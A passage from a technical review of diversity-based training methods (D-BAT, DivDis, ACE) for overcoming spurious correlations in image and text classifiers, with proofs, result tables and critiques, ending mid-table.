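Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the other feature in the smallest possible case, where an image consists of only a colour c and a shape s. The training set is the one from the running example. The first model predicts the class with complete certainty using colour alone, so p₁(1) = c. The unlabelled set has equal numbers of red round objects and blue squares.

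For a red round object, p₁(1) = 1 and p₁(0) = 0, so the agreement loss is −log p₂(0). For a blue square it is the other way round, and the loss is −log p₂(1). The average over the unlabelled set is

½ × (−log p₂(0 for red and round)) + ½ × (−log p₂(1 for blue and square))

Neither term can be negative, and each is zero only when the probability inside it is 1. At the minimum, the second model therefore outputs 0 for red round objects and 1 for blue squares. The training labels already require 0 for blue round objects and 1 for red squares. All four outputs equal s, so the second model's predictions depend on shape alone, which completes the proof.

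Both kinds of conflicting image are necessary. Without the red round objects, the second model only has to output 1 for blue squares, and the rule "1 if either feature is 1" does that as well as the shape rule. Without the blue squares, it only has to output 0 for red round objects, and "1 only if both features are 1" works just as well. An unlabelled set of only blue round objects and red squares would be useless, because the second model could not disagree on them without misclassifying its training images. The theorem's wording also allows blue round and red square objects paired with the wrong label, but the proof uses only the conflicting images.

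The proof represents each input only by its colour and shape, not by pixels, so the second model cannot respond to anything else. It also considers only the best possible solution and does not show whether gradient descent would find it. Photographs contain many other properties that a network could use to disagree, so the theorem needs support from experiments.

### Results with two models

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets with complete correlation and three more realistic ones. In the coloured MNIST set, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training. In the other two artificial sets, a zero or a one sits above a second picture, which is a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST in one set and a car or truck from CIFAR-10 in the other. For all three artificial sets, they trained versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, in five runs.

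The experiments used two sources of unlabelled images. One was the test distribution, in which the colour or the digit is random. The other was images of a different kind, such as a digit above a frog or a cat instead of a car or a truck. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of an ordinary model and then of the better of the two D-BAT models.

| Dataset | Unlabelled images from the test distribution | Unlabelled images of a different kind |
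|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |

On the artificial datasets, these accuracies are for predicting the complex feature when the simple feature is randomised. The better model was chosen using labelled validation images in which the simple feature was also random. This selection also uses outside information, though it is milder than oracle selection on the test data.

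The gains on coloured digits and clothes are very large for an ensemble of two models. Teney and colleagues had abandoned an earlier, two-colour version of coloured MNIST as "ridiculously simple and unrealistic", because its colours were separate input channels that a network could easily tell apart. The ten-colour version is slightly harder. The combined pictures avoid the objection, because a network has to extract both features from pixels.

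The vehicles were harder. D-BAT raised accuracy from chance to 73.3%, so the second model did use the photographs, but GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on cars and trucks in the earlier experiments. GoogLeNet is much larger than LeNet, so the gap can't be attributed to D-BAT alone. D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled set contained no cars or trucks.

Missing classes sometimes do less harm. In the second version of the coloured MNIST test, the training and test sets contained only the digits zero to four, so guessing would score 20%, and the unlabelled set contained the digits five to nine in random colours. D-BAT still reached 90.1%. It also did well on coats and dresses when the unlabelled data contained only other kinds of clothing. Performance suffered most on the vehicles, perhaps because a frog has little in common with a car, whereas a five shares strokes with a three and a shirt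 looks like a coat.

The realistic datasets gave mixed results. In Waterbirds, 5% of training images have the wrong background, so the background doesn't fully predict the label, and an ordinary model already scores 86.0%. In Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, models were trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. D-BAT made no clear difference there, whether the unlabelled images were ordinary photographs or artworks. Averaging two D-BAT models beat averaging two ordinary ones by 0.7 and 0.6 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The gain was by far the largest on Camelyon17, the set of tissue images from several hospitals.

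### Recognising the unlabelled set

D-BAT in effect trains the second model on reversed labels for the unlabelled data, and its main weakness is that the model can fit these labels by detecting which images are unlabelled. Suppose the unlabelled photographs come from another camera and have a faint yellow tint. The second model could learn the rule "go by colour, but give the opposite answer if the image has a yellow tint". This rule gets every training label right and disagrees with the first model on every unlabelled image, so it minimises both parts of the loss without using shape.

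The rule is no more accurate than the first model on tinted test images with random colours. The first model is right on the half where colour matches shape, and the rule, which reverses its answers, is right on the other half, so both have 50% accuracy. A network can probably detect a tint more easily than a shape, so the simplicity bias now favours the tint.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when it is easier to distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images than to learn a new feature. This fits the results on the artificial datasets. When the unlabelled set contains the same objects in new combinations, a blue square is unfamiliar only because blue and square never appeared together in training. A model can't detect that without extracting the shape, so the shortcut requires the feature that D-BAT is trying to recover. With a digit above a frog, a model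 can recognise the image as unfamiliar from the frog alone. But the frog set also contained no vehicles that conflicted with the digits, so the 58.0% could be due to the missing conflicts as well as to the shortcut.

A better disagreement loss would not rule out the tint rule, which already achieves the most disagreement possible. The guarantee from Marchant and colleagues allows the second model to be any function, including this one. Only the unlabelled images and the limits of the network can rule it out. The images should combine the known features in new ways but otherwise resemble the training images as closely as possible. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) also found that D-BAT's performance depends heavily on the proportions in which the unlabelled set mixes the features.

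The shortcut does less harm if the ensemble is meant to give low confidence on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled images, and then tested them on CIFAR-100, which has other classes. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these unfamiliar images a probability above 0.9 for some class. Most of the probabilities from the D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7, and accuracy on the five known classes dropped only from 92% to 91.2%. That is useful, but an ensemble whose members simply disagree on anything unfamiliar would also give low confidence, so the experiment is not evidence that the models learned different features.

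### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best value of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001 in the experiments. The larger networks used these values:

| Dataset | Network | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes | ResNet-18 | 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.0001 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 0.00001 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 0.000001 |

Pagliardini and colleagues offer two reasons for the spread in penalty weights. A large network can more easily learn to recognise the unlabelled set and disagree there, so it needs a weaker penalty than a small one. The penalty should also be weaker when the unlabelled images resemble the training images, because the first model is then probably right about many of them, and disagreeing on those means making mistakes. Network size can't be the main reason for the differences in the table, since the two values for ResNet-18 differ by a factor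 of 20,000.

A short calculation shows how similar images cause trouble. Let the unlabelled set contain all four combinations of colour and shape equally often, and let the first model be certain. Red squares make up half of the training images, where their label is 1, and a quarter of the unlabelled images, where the penalty favours the answer 0. The second model's probability p of answering 1 for a red square then minimises

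−½ log p − (α/4) log(1 − p)

and the solution is p = 1/(1 + α/2). With α = 0.1 the model is still 95% sure of the right answer. With α = 1 its confidence drops to 67%, and above α = 2 it misclassifies its own training images. Random test distributions like those of the two-class artificial datasets contain exactly this mixture.

On real data, the first model may be right about most of the unlabelled set. If there are two classes and it correctly classifies 80% of the images from a new hospital, a second model that disagrees on every image is right about only 20%. The best result on Camelyon17 was far from complete disagreement. Models with accuracies of 80.3% and 93.1% can differ on at most 26.6% of the test images, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ.

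The reason for such a large gain on Camelyon17 is therefore unclear. With α at one millionth, an unlabelled image pushes the second model's raw score at most a millionth as hard as a completely misclassified training image does. The push from a training image weakens as the model learns to classify it, but only becomes that weak once the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9999%. One millionth was the smallest weight that Pagliardini and colleagues tried on this dataset, so a smaller one might have worked as well or better.

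Part of the gain may have come simply from showing the network images from the new hospital. ResNets contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using averages over recent images, and those averages may have shifted towards the new hospital regardless of the penalty. Training with α set to zero, while still passing the same unlabelled images through the network, would help to settle this. Until someone does that, the artificial datasets are the better evidence that disagreement itself works.

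Pagliardini and colleagues chose α by accuracy on labelled validation images, so even this setting depends on outside information. Tuning and training on the three realistic datasets together took about two weeks on a V100 data-centre graphics processor.

### Limiting disagreement to unfamiliar images

Another way to prevent excessive disagreement is to stop training early. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, developed this for a different purpose, detecting examples of new classes, such as X-rays of a new disease, in an unlabelled set that also contains familiar ones. The models should disagree on the new classes and agree on the rest.

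Each model starts as a copy of an accurate classifier. It then trains further on the correctly labelled images and the whole unlabelled set, with every unlabelled image given the same arbitrary label. This label differs from model to model. For most familiar images in the unlabelled set, it contradicts the labels of similar images in the correctly labelled set, and networks tend to learn such contradictory examples late. They learn the arbitrary label sooner for images from new classes, which have no correctly labelled counterparts. Training ends when accuracy on labelled validation images begins to fall, a sign that the disagreement has begun to spread to familiar images.

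Țifrea and colleagues proved that a suitable stopping time exists for a network with one hidden layer when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. In one experiment, five CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and the other five were new. These ensembles scored 0.89 at telling new images from familiar ones, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ensembles and, again, 0.5 for guessing. On house numbers, with five digits familiar and five new, they raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95.

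Early stopping would help D-BAT with unlabelled images that the first model already classifies correctly, but it probably wouldn't stop the second model from learning to tell unlabelled images from training images, as a novelty detector does. Networks learn the easiest differences first, so early stopping would be less effective against a faint yellow tint than against a difference in shape.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) also consider complete correlation, but they require their models to disagree on only part of the unlabelled inputs.

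### Training in turn or all at once

D-BAT trains its models one after another, while the gradient penalty works better when all models train together. Each group of researchers compared sequential and simultaneous training, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions.

Teney and colleagues began with sequential training and built the parallel version only as a baseline. To their surprise, the baseline performed better, and they could not get the sequential version to match it. Each new model in the sequence differed only slightly from the one before. On the collages, a new model would rely on another pixel of the MNIST digit, and even after a very large number of models, none relied on a different part of the image. This happened whether the penalty compared a new model with its predecessor alone or with all earlier models.

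Pagliardini and colleagues had some success with simultaneous training but found it unstable. It also tended to produce more complicated models and lose the simplest one, which they want to keep because nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the misleading one. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, sequential training gave a simple vertical boundary and then a more complex one based on the other coordinate. Simultaneous training gave two boundaries, both more complicated than the vertical one.

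In the colour and shape example, training two models together on the usual labels can fail to produce the simplest model. With blue squares and red round objects as the unlabelled set, one possible solution is a colour model and a shape model. Another is a model that predicts 1 only if both features are 1, paired with a model that predicts 1 if either feature is 1. This second pair also fits the training data and disagrees on every unlabelled image, so its loss is equally low, but neither of its models isolates a feature. Fixing the first model as a colour model rules this pair out.

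The two findings are compatible because the penalties measure different things. A second model can satisfy a gradient penalty merely by relying on a different pixel of the same digit. Its predictions would still be nearly the same as the first model's, so D-BAT would penalise it almost as heavily as an exact copy. Sequential training is therefore much less likely to stall in this way under D-BAT, provided that the unlabelled images contain conflicting features and are hard to tell apart from the training images. The evidence on both sides is thin. Teney and colleagues report their comparison in an informal list of things that did not work, and Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate theirs with decision boundaries on toy data.

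## DivDis: making predictions independent, then choosing with a few labels

Two models can contradict each other on every unlabelled image and still use the same feature. The yellow-tint rule, for example, uses colour but reverses the colour model's answers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) raise the same problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains models to make statistically independent predictions instead of opposite ones, then uses a few labels to choose between the models. DivDis and D-BAT came out in the same month and appeared at the same conference.

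### One network with several heads

D-BAT trains a separate network for each model, but DivDis trains only one. Its backbone, which is everything except the last layer, turns an image into a list of feature values. Several small classifiers, called heads, each predict the label from this list. In the running example, one head should end up using colour and another shape.

Sharing the backbone saves a lot of computation. On the four-picture collages, a network with four heads had 3,496 weights, while eight separate models with the gradient penalty had 27,152. A training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one because the network processes a batch of unlabelled images as well as a labelled batch, but extra heads add very little time.

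A frozen backbone might have lost the shape information. DivDis trains the backbone along with the heads, so the penalty can push the backbone to extract shape. This seems to happen late in training. On a toy problem with points on a plane, both heads learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 steps, and only then moved to boundaries based on different coordinates.

### The mutual-information penalty

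Mutual information measures how much one model's prediction tells you about another's. For two heads it is

I = Σₐ Σ_b p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which one head predicts class a and the other predicts class b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. If the predictions are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is zero, and therefore the sum is too.

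Suppose instead that two heads always give the same answer and predict each class half the time. Then p(0, 0) and p(1, 1) are both ½, and the mutual information is 2 × ½ × ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two classes. Heads that always give opposite answers have the same mutual information, because each prediction still determines the other.

During training, Lee and colleagues estimate p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each image and averaging over the batch. Pagliardini and colleagues object that a good estimate needs most of the unlabelled set. This is less of a problem with two classes, which give only four combinations to estimate. The 65 classes of Office-Home would give 4,225 combinations, far more than there are images in a normal batch.

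The penalty has a loophole. A head that predicts class 0 for every unlabelled image has zero mutual information with any other head, even if it has learned nothing new. DivDis closes this loophole with a balance term for each head,

Σₐ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where q(a) is the share of images expected to belong to class a, usually taken from the training labels. If both classes should be equally common, predicting a single class for everything costs 0.69. The full quantity to minimise is

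(sum of the heads' training losses) + λ₁ × (mutual information, summed over pairs of heads) + λ₂ × (sum of the balance terms)

### Independence compared with disagreement

The colour and shape example shows how this penalty differs from D-BAT's. The values below compare a colour model with each rule that fits the training labels. The unlabelled set contains either only blue squares and red round objects, so the features always conflict, or all four combinations equally often, so they conflict half the time. The mutual information values are for models that are certain of their answers. D-BAT's loss is infinite when two certain models agree, so its values are for models that give their chosen class a probability of 0.9.

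| Compared with the colour model | Mutual information, always in conflict | Mutual information, half in conflict | D-BAT loss, always in conflict | D-BAT loss, half in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another colour model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Shape model | 0.69 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 1.34 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 1.34 |

When the features always conflict, mutual information doesn't help find the shape model. The shape model contradicts the colour model on every image, but it gets the same penalty as an exact copy of the colour model. The two combined rules get no mutual information penalty because each predicts a single class for the whole set. The balance term penalises them, but a head that gives both classes a probability of one half on every conflicting image avoids both penalties. D-BAT's loss, by contrast, is clearly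 lowest for the shape model.

When the features conflict half the time, knowing that an object is red doesn't help predict whether it is square. The shape model is then the only one in the table with zero mutual information. It also has the lowest D-BAT loss, but its average of 0.96 combines 0.20 on the conflicting images with 1.71 on the others. The shape model can reduce the 1.71 only by moving towards contradicting the colour model on blue round objects and red squares, where both models are right. Its mutual information is already at the minimum, so that loss doesn't push it away from the training labels. This may be why Lee and colleagues could use values of λ₁ from 1 to 1,000, while D-BAT mostly needed much smaller weights, although the two losses are not on the same scale.

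Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure in theory, and support this with a toy experiment. The training points lie in two opposite quarters of a square, so a horizontal boundary, a vertical one or any boundary in between separates the classes. They kept one classifier's boundary horizontal and rotated another's. Disagreement was greatest when the second boundary was vertical, which is the solution they wanted, but mutual information was lowest when that boundary was diagonal.

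Their result is correct for their unlabelled points, which came only from the two quarters where the features conflict. A diagonal boundary cuts each of those quarters in half, so its predictions are independent of the horizontal classifier's. But they present it as a flaw in the DivDis paper's toy experiment, and in the published version of that experiment the unlabelled points cover all four quarters. With points spread evenly over the square, the mutual information with the horizontal classifier is 0 for the vertical boundary and 0.13 for the diagonal one, and both measures select the vertical boundary.

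So the objection applies only to some unlabelled sets. D-BAT suits images collected specifically to break the correlation, and DivDis suits a set in which the features are unrelated. For DivDis, the features do not have to be exactly unrelated. If they conflict in 60% of the images, the mutual information between a colour model and a shape model is only 0.02. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* confirms that DivDis, like D-BAT, is sensitive to the proportion of images in which the features conflict.

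Independence has an advantage over disagreement when there are more than two models. In a two-class task, D-BAT pushes a third model towards uncertainty wherever the first two disagree. But models that rely on colour, shape and texture respectively can all make independent predictions if the three features vary independently in the unlabelled set.

It also makes simultaneous training safer. Under D-BAT's loss, the two combined rules could be as good a pair as colour and shape. When the features conflict half the time, the mutual information between the combined rules is 0.08, compared with zero for colour and shape.

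The penalty also rules out the yellow-tint rule, whose mutual information with the colour model is 0.69, but it does not rule out every shortcut of this kind. For example, a model could go by brightness if the image has a yellow tint and by colour otherwise. This rule fits the training labels without using shape, and if brightness is unrelated to colour, its predictions on the tinted images are independent of the colour model's. DivDis therefore also needs unlabelled images that are hard to tell apart from the training images.

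### Choosing a head with a few labels

Training produces a colour head and a shape head, and choosing between them requires outside information. Lee and colleagues suggest three ways to get it.

By default, DivDis selects the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most for a person to label. It measures this by adding up the differences between the heads' probabilities for each image. Suppose the colour head gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 for a red round object and the shape head gives it 0.02, a difference of 0.97. For a red square, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, a difference of 0.02, so the person labels the red round object.

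With two classes, exactly one of the two heads is right about that object. If the label is 0, the colour head is wrong and the user keeps the shape head. One label is enough if it is correct and one of the heads follows the intended rule exactly.

More labels are needed when either condition fails. If 10% of labels are wrong, a single label selects the wrong head 10% of the time, but a majority vote over three labels does so only 2.8% of the time. If the heads mix features and the better one is right on 70% of the contested images, one label leads to the wrong choice 30% of the time, and reducing this to 5% takes 15 labels. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, though one was enough for the images that combine a digit and a vehicle.

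Labelling random images is simpler, and it can happen before training, but labels for images on which the heads agree are wasted. If the heads differ on half the images, five random labels include at least one contested image 97% of the time. If they differ on only 5% of the images, it takes 59 labels to reach a 95% chance. On the digit-and-vehicle images, Lee and colleagues found that 32 random labels were enough. They also prove that the best of N heads can be found with

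m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best two heads and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong choice. For two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 36 labels. If the gap is 10 points, it gives 877. The number of heads matters much less, since going from two heads to a hundred only raises the 36 to 67. These are guarantees for the worst case, so fewer labels will often do.

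The third way uses no new labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. On a digit-and-vehicle training image, both heads predicted the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for the first head and the vehicle for the second. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can then choose the second head. This would probably not work if the features were the colour and shape of a single object, because both heads would respond to the same part of the image.

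### Results on images and text

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on three existing benchmarks after removing the exceptions to the correlation from the training data. They dropped 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. They built four tasks from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, each with one attribute as the label and another that matched it completely. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its misleading feature is the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", which tend to appear in contradictions. The unlabelled data came from the original validation sets, which still contain the exceptions.

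The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature it handles worst. A model that relies entirely on the background would score zero on Waterbirds. Guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on the other tasks. The Group DRO method gives more weight to the group with the highest training loss.

| Task (misleading feature) | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
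|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, mouth open (lipstick) | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, attractive (smile) | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 34.0 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

DivDis did much better than the alternatives on most of these tasks. The exception was wavy hair, where it scored lower than even ordinary training. The ordinary network already scored 71.9% on that task, so it was probably using the hair, and pushing for a different feature may have done more harm than good. Average accuracy on the task also fell, from 87.0% to 80.6%.

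The balance term raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on Waterbirds and from 67.6% to 71.5% on MultiNLI. It slightly lowered accuracy on the first two CelebA tasks.

The comparison in the table favours DivDis, because the other methods had neither the unlabelled data nor the 16 labels used to choose a head. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on Waterbirds and CelebA with two stronger baselines. One was ordinary training with between 4 and 128 labelled exceptions added to the training data. The other, deep feature reweighting, trained a network normally, then refitted its last layer on the same number of labelled examples, balanced across the groups. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either baseline with 128. This makes sense, since choosing between two trained heads takes far less information than fitting a new layer.

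Choosing a model with labels doesn't by itself explain the improvement. On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary models from different seeds and used labels to pick the better one, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%. Averaging the two models gave 34.8%, and the 2021 gradient penalty, also with only two models, gave 33.4%. All three results are more than 45 points below DivDis. Oddly, they are also far above the 7.0% for a single ordinary network, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

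On the digit-and-vehicle images, DivDis scored over 75% at recognising the vehicle, while ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Group DRO stayed at 50%. D-BAT scored 73.3%, which is very close to DivDis, so neither penalty has a clear advantage here.

### Four features and medical images

Lee and colleagues used the four-picture collages to test whether DivDis can separate more than two features. They gave it unlabelled collages whose four blocks varied independently, an advantage the gradient penalty did not have. They also reran the gradient penalty with their own code, and repeated the tests on images of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head or model for each block, so it again relies on oracle selection.

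| Collection | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, rerun | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, larger images | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, larger images | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |

With four heads, DivDis learned to use the house numbers and the garments, but hardly any of the vehicle feature, on which the attainable accuracy is 68.7%. The gradient penalty did better on the vehicles when the images were small, but failed completely when they were large. The three-pixel example suggests that this is because the digit grows from 64 pixels to 256, so many more models can have orthogonal gradients while using only the digit. DivDis compares predictions, which the number of pixels does not directly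 affect.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many patients with pneumothorax already have a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. DivDis raised the score for separating the classes from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain, and barely changed it for patients with one, from 0.904 to 0.902. This is the desired pattern, but the gain is small. The experiment also required knowing which patients had drains, because half of the images in the unlabelled set had to show one.

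DivDis reached 90.4% on the tissue images of Camelyon17. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

Lee and colleagues claim that users can set λ₁ and λ₂ using only labelled images like the training data. On the standard version of Waterbirds, settings that gave high accuracy on such images also gave high worst-group accuracy. But the smallest λ₁ they tried there was 1. With no penalty, a network can do well on images like its training data by using the background, so this relationship can't hold when λ₁ is zero.

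DivDis's results on the standard CelebA benchmark were also less encouraging. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, whether or not the tuning used group labels. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

### Why one model's uncertainty is a poor guide

DivDis needs at least two models to decide which images to label. Active learning, which repeatedly retrains a model on newly labelled examples, usually labels the examples that a single model is least certain about. This works badly once the model has learned a misleading feature. A model that relies on colour may be 99% confident about both a red square and a red round object, so its uncertainty gives no reason to label the red round object first.

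*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simple classifier on two correlated features is confidently wrong about a large region where the features conflict. Labelling the points where the classifier is most uncertain misses that region and uses labels on points it already gets right.

Their remedy uses metadata, such as the hospital or camera an image came from. They average the model's uncertainty over the images from each source and take most labels from the sources with the highest averages. In a test on coloured digits, 10% of the 4,000 unlabelled images broke the usual correlation, and all of them came from one of four sources. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach a given worst-group accuracy.

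| Labels chosen by | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty of a source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Uncertainty about each image | 350 | 736 | not reached |
| Random choice | not reached | not reached | not reached |

A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide, but it still beat random choice. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues argue that a model is more uncertain about exceptions on average, even though its uncertainty about any one image is unreliable. This may not hold under extreme simplicity bias, because a network that does not use shape at all should be no less certain about exceptions.

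On Camelyon17, choosing labels by uncertainty was at first no better than choosing them at random. Reaching 70% accuracy on the worst hospital took 48 labels chosen by uncertainty and 35 chosen at random. Reaching 90% took 370 labels with uncertainty and 66 with the source averages, while random choice never reached it.

All of these experiments started from a pretrained network. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that pretraining matters for active learning when a misleading feature is present, so the results could differ a lot for networks trained from scratch.

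DivDis chooses which examples to label by comparing the heads' predictions, so it doesn't rely on either head's uncertainty. A colour head and a shape head can both be 99% confident about a red round object, and it is still worth labelling if they give opposite answers. This only works if training has produced a shape head. If both heads use colour, they agree on the red round object, and their predictions give no reason to label it.

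## How the unlabelled data and the pretrained network change the result

Whether training produces a shape model depends partly on choices unrelated to the penalty. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, first posted in December 2023, researchers at EPFL (a Swiss university) and IBM varied two of these choices, the mixture of images in the unlabelled set and the network that training starts from. They ran D-BAT and DivDis from the published code and assumed that the user can identify the best model afterwards, so a low score means that no model in the collection learned the intended feature well.

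### How often the features conflict

The first experiment used the completely correlated digit-and-vehicle and digit-and-garment images from the D-BAT tests. In the unlabelled set, the share of images in which the two pictures conflicted ranged from none to all. The researchers trained small LeNets. To compare the losses more fairly, they added a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

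D-BAT worked best when the features conflicted in every unlabelled image, and DivDis worked best when they conflicted in half of them. With other proportions, accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images fell by up to 30 points.

D-BAT roughly trains its second model on the reverse of the first model's predictions. These reversed predictions are all correct if the digit always indicates the wrong vehicle, but only half are correct if it does so half the time. DivDis instead pushes for predictions that are unrelated to the digit, which suits the second case because the vehicle is then also unrelated to the digit.

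This makes D-BAT's ideal unlabelled set hard to collect, because picking out the images that the first model gets wrong requires labels, which the method is meant to do without.

The researchers also proved the result for a square of points like the one Pagliardini and colleagues used, with the first model's boundary horizontal and the intended boundary vertical. When every unlabelled point conflicts, D-BAT finds the vertical boundary, while DivDis finds the diagonal one, which classifies 75% of the whole square correctly. When three quarters of the points conflict, the DivDis boundary is 34 degrees from vertical and classifies 83% correctly. When half of the points conflict, the DivDis boundary is exactly vertical.

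At that mixture, D-BAT's second model in the proof reverses the first model's predictions and misclassifies its own training data. The proof assumes both models are completely certain, so the loss becomes infinite if they agree on a single unlabelled point. Classifiers trained in practice are never that certain, and their decision boundaries rotated gradually as the mixture changed.

Too strong a penalty could explain part of D-BAT's decline. The researchers gave the penalty a weight of 5 in the image experiments, while Pagliardini and colleagues had used weights between 0.000001 and 1. But the pattern stayed the same when the researchers used labelled validation images to choose the best weight for each mixture. D-BAT can still be useful on a half-conflicting set, since the 73.3% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported for the vehicles came from such a mixture.

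The effect was much smaller on real photographs. In a version of CelebA, the label was hair colour, and gender matched it completely in training. Average test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Unlabelled images in conflict | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Half | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| None | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method did best on the mixture the theory predicts, but by less than two points. Having any conflicts in the set made a much larger difference, raising D-BAT's score by about 10 points and DivDis's by about 13. DivDis also did as well as D-BAT on the mixture that suits D-BAT. So the 30-point drop is probably not a good guide to results on photographs, at least when an ordinary network already makes some use of the intended feature.

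### A penalty with an adjustable conflict rate

Daniels and colleagues later found the same two optimum mixtures on six datasets, with conflicts in 10% to 100% of the unlabelled examples. For one of the datasets, a version of MultiNLI, they used BERT, an early language model. D-BAT performed poorly at most mixtures. They suspect this is because neither feature is much simpler than the other in some datasets, so the first model may mix the two. The comparison also put D-BAT at some disadvantage, since each of its two models trained for only half as many passes over the data.

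They also point out that independent features don't always conflict half the time. If feature 1 is present in a share p of the images and feature 2 in a share q, independence means that they conflict in a share

p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

For two features that are each present in 10% of images, this is only 18%. The right mixture for DivDis therefore depends on how common each feature is.

Their own method, ACE, lets the user set a minimum share of conflicts. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the 50 images for which "first head 0, second head 1" is most probable and the 50 for which the reverse is most probable. It trains the heads to be more confident in those answers and ignores the other 900 images. In practice, it repeats this selection for every batch and usually raises the minimum from zero in steps, so the clearest disagreements come first.

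A colour head and a shape head bring this loss to zero if the set contains at least 50 conflicts of each kind. Additional conflicts do no harm in theory, and the loss does not push the heads to disagree on blue round objects or red squares. If the minimum is set above the true share of conflicts, however, the heads have to disagree on images where the features agree.

With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when 10% of examples conflicted, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it was the best method when at least half of the examples conflicted and did poorly when fewer did. The user therefore still has to know something about how often examples conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many minimums and taking the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the validation loss. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately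 well on photographs, but they decided how much worsening counted as noticeable after seeing the test results.

### Ten starting networks

The second experiment in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* kept the data fixed and changed the network. Eight of the ten candidates had already been trained (pretrained) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and two started from random weights. Each was either a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, or a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Five of the pretraining schemes, SwAV to Dino in the table, don't use labels. The "robust" network was trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input.

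The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, as percentages over three runs. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures are for its better head.

| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
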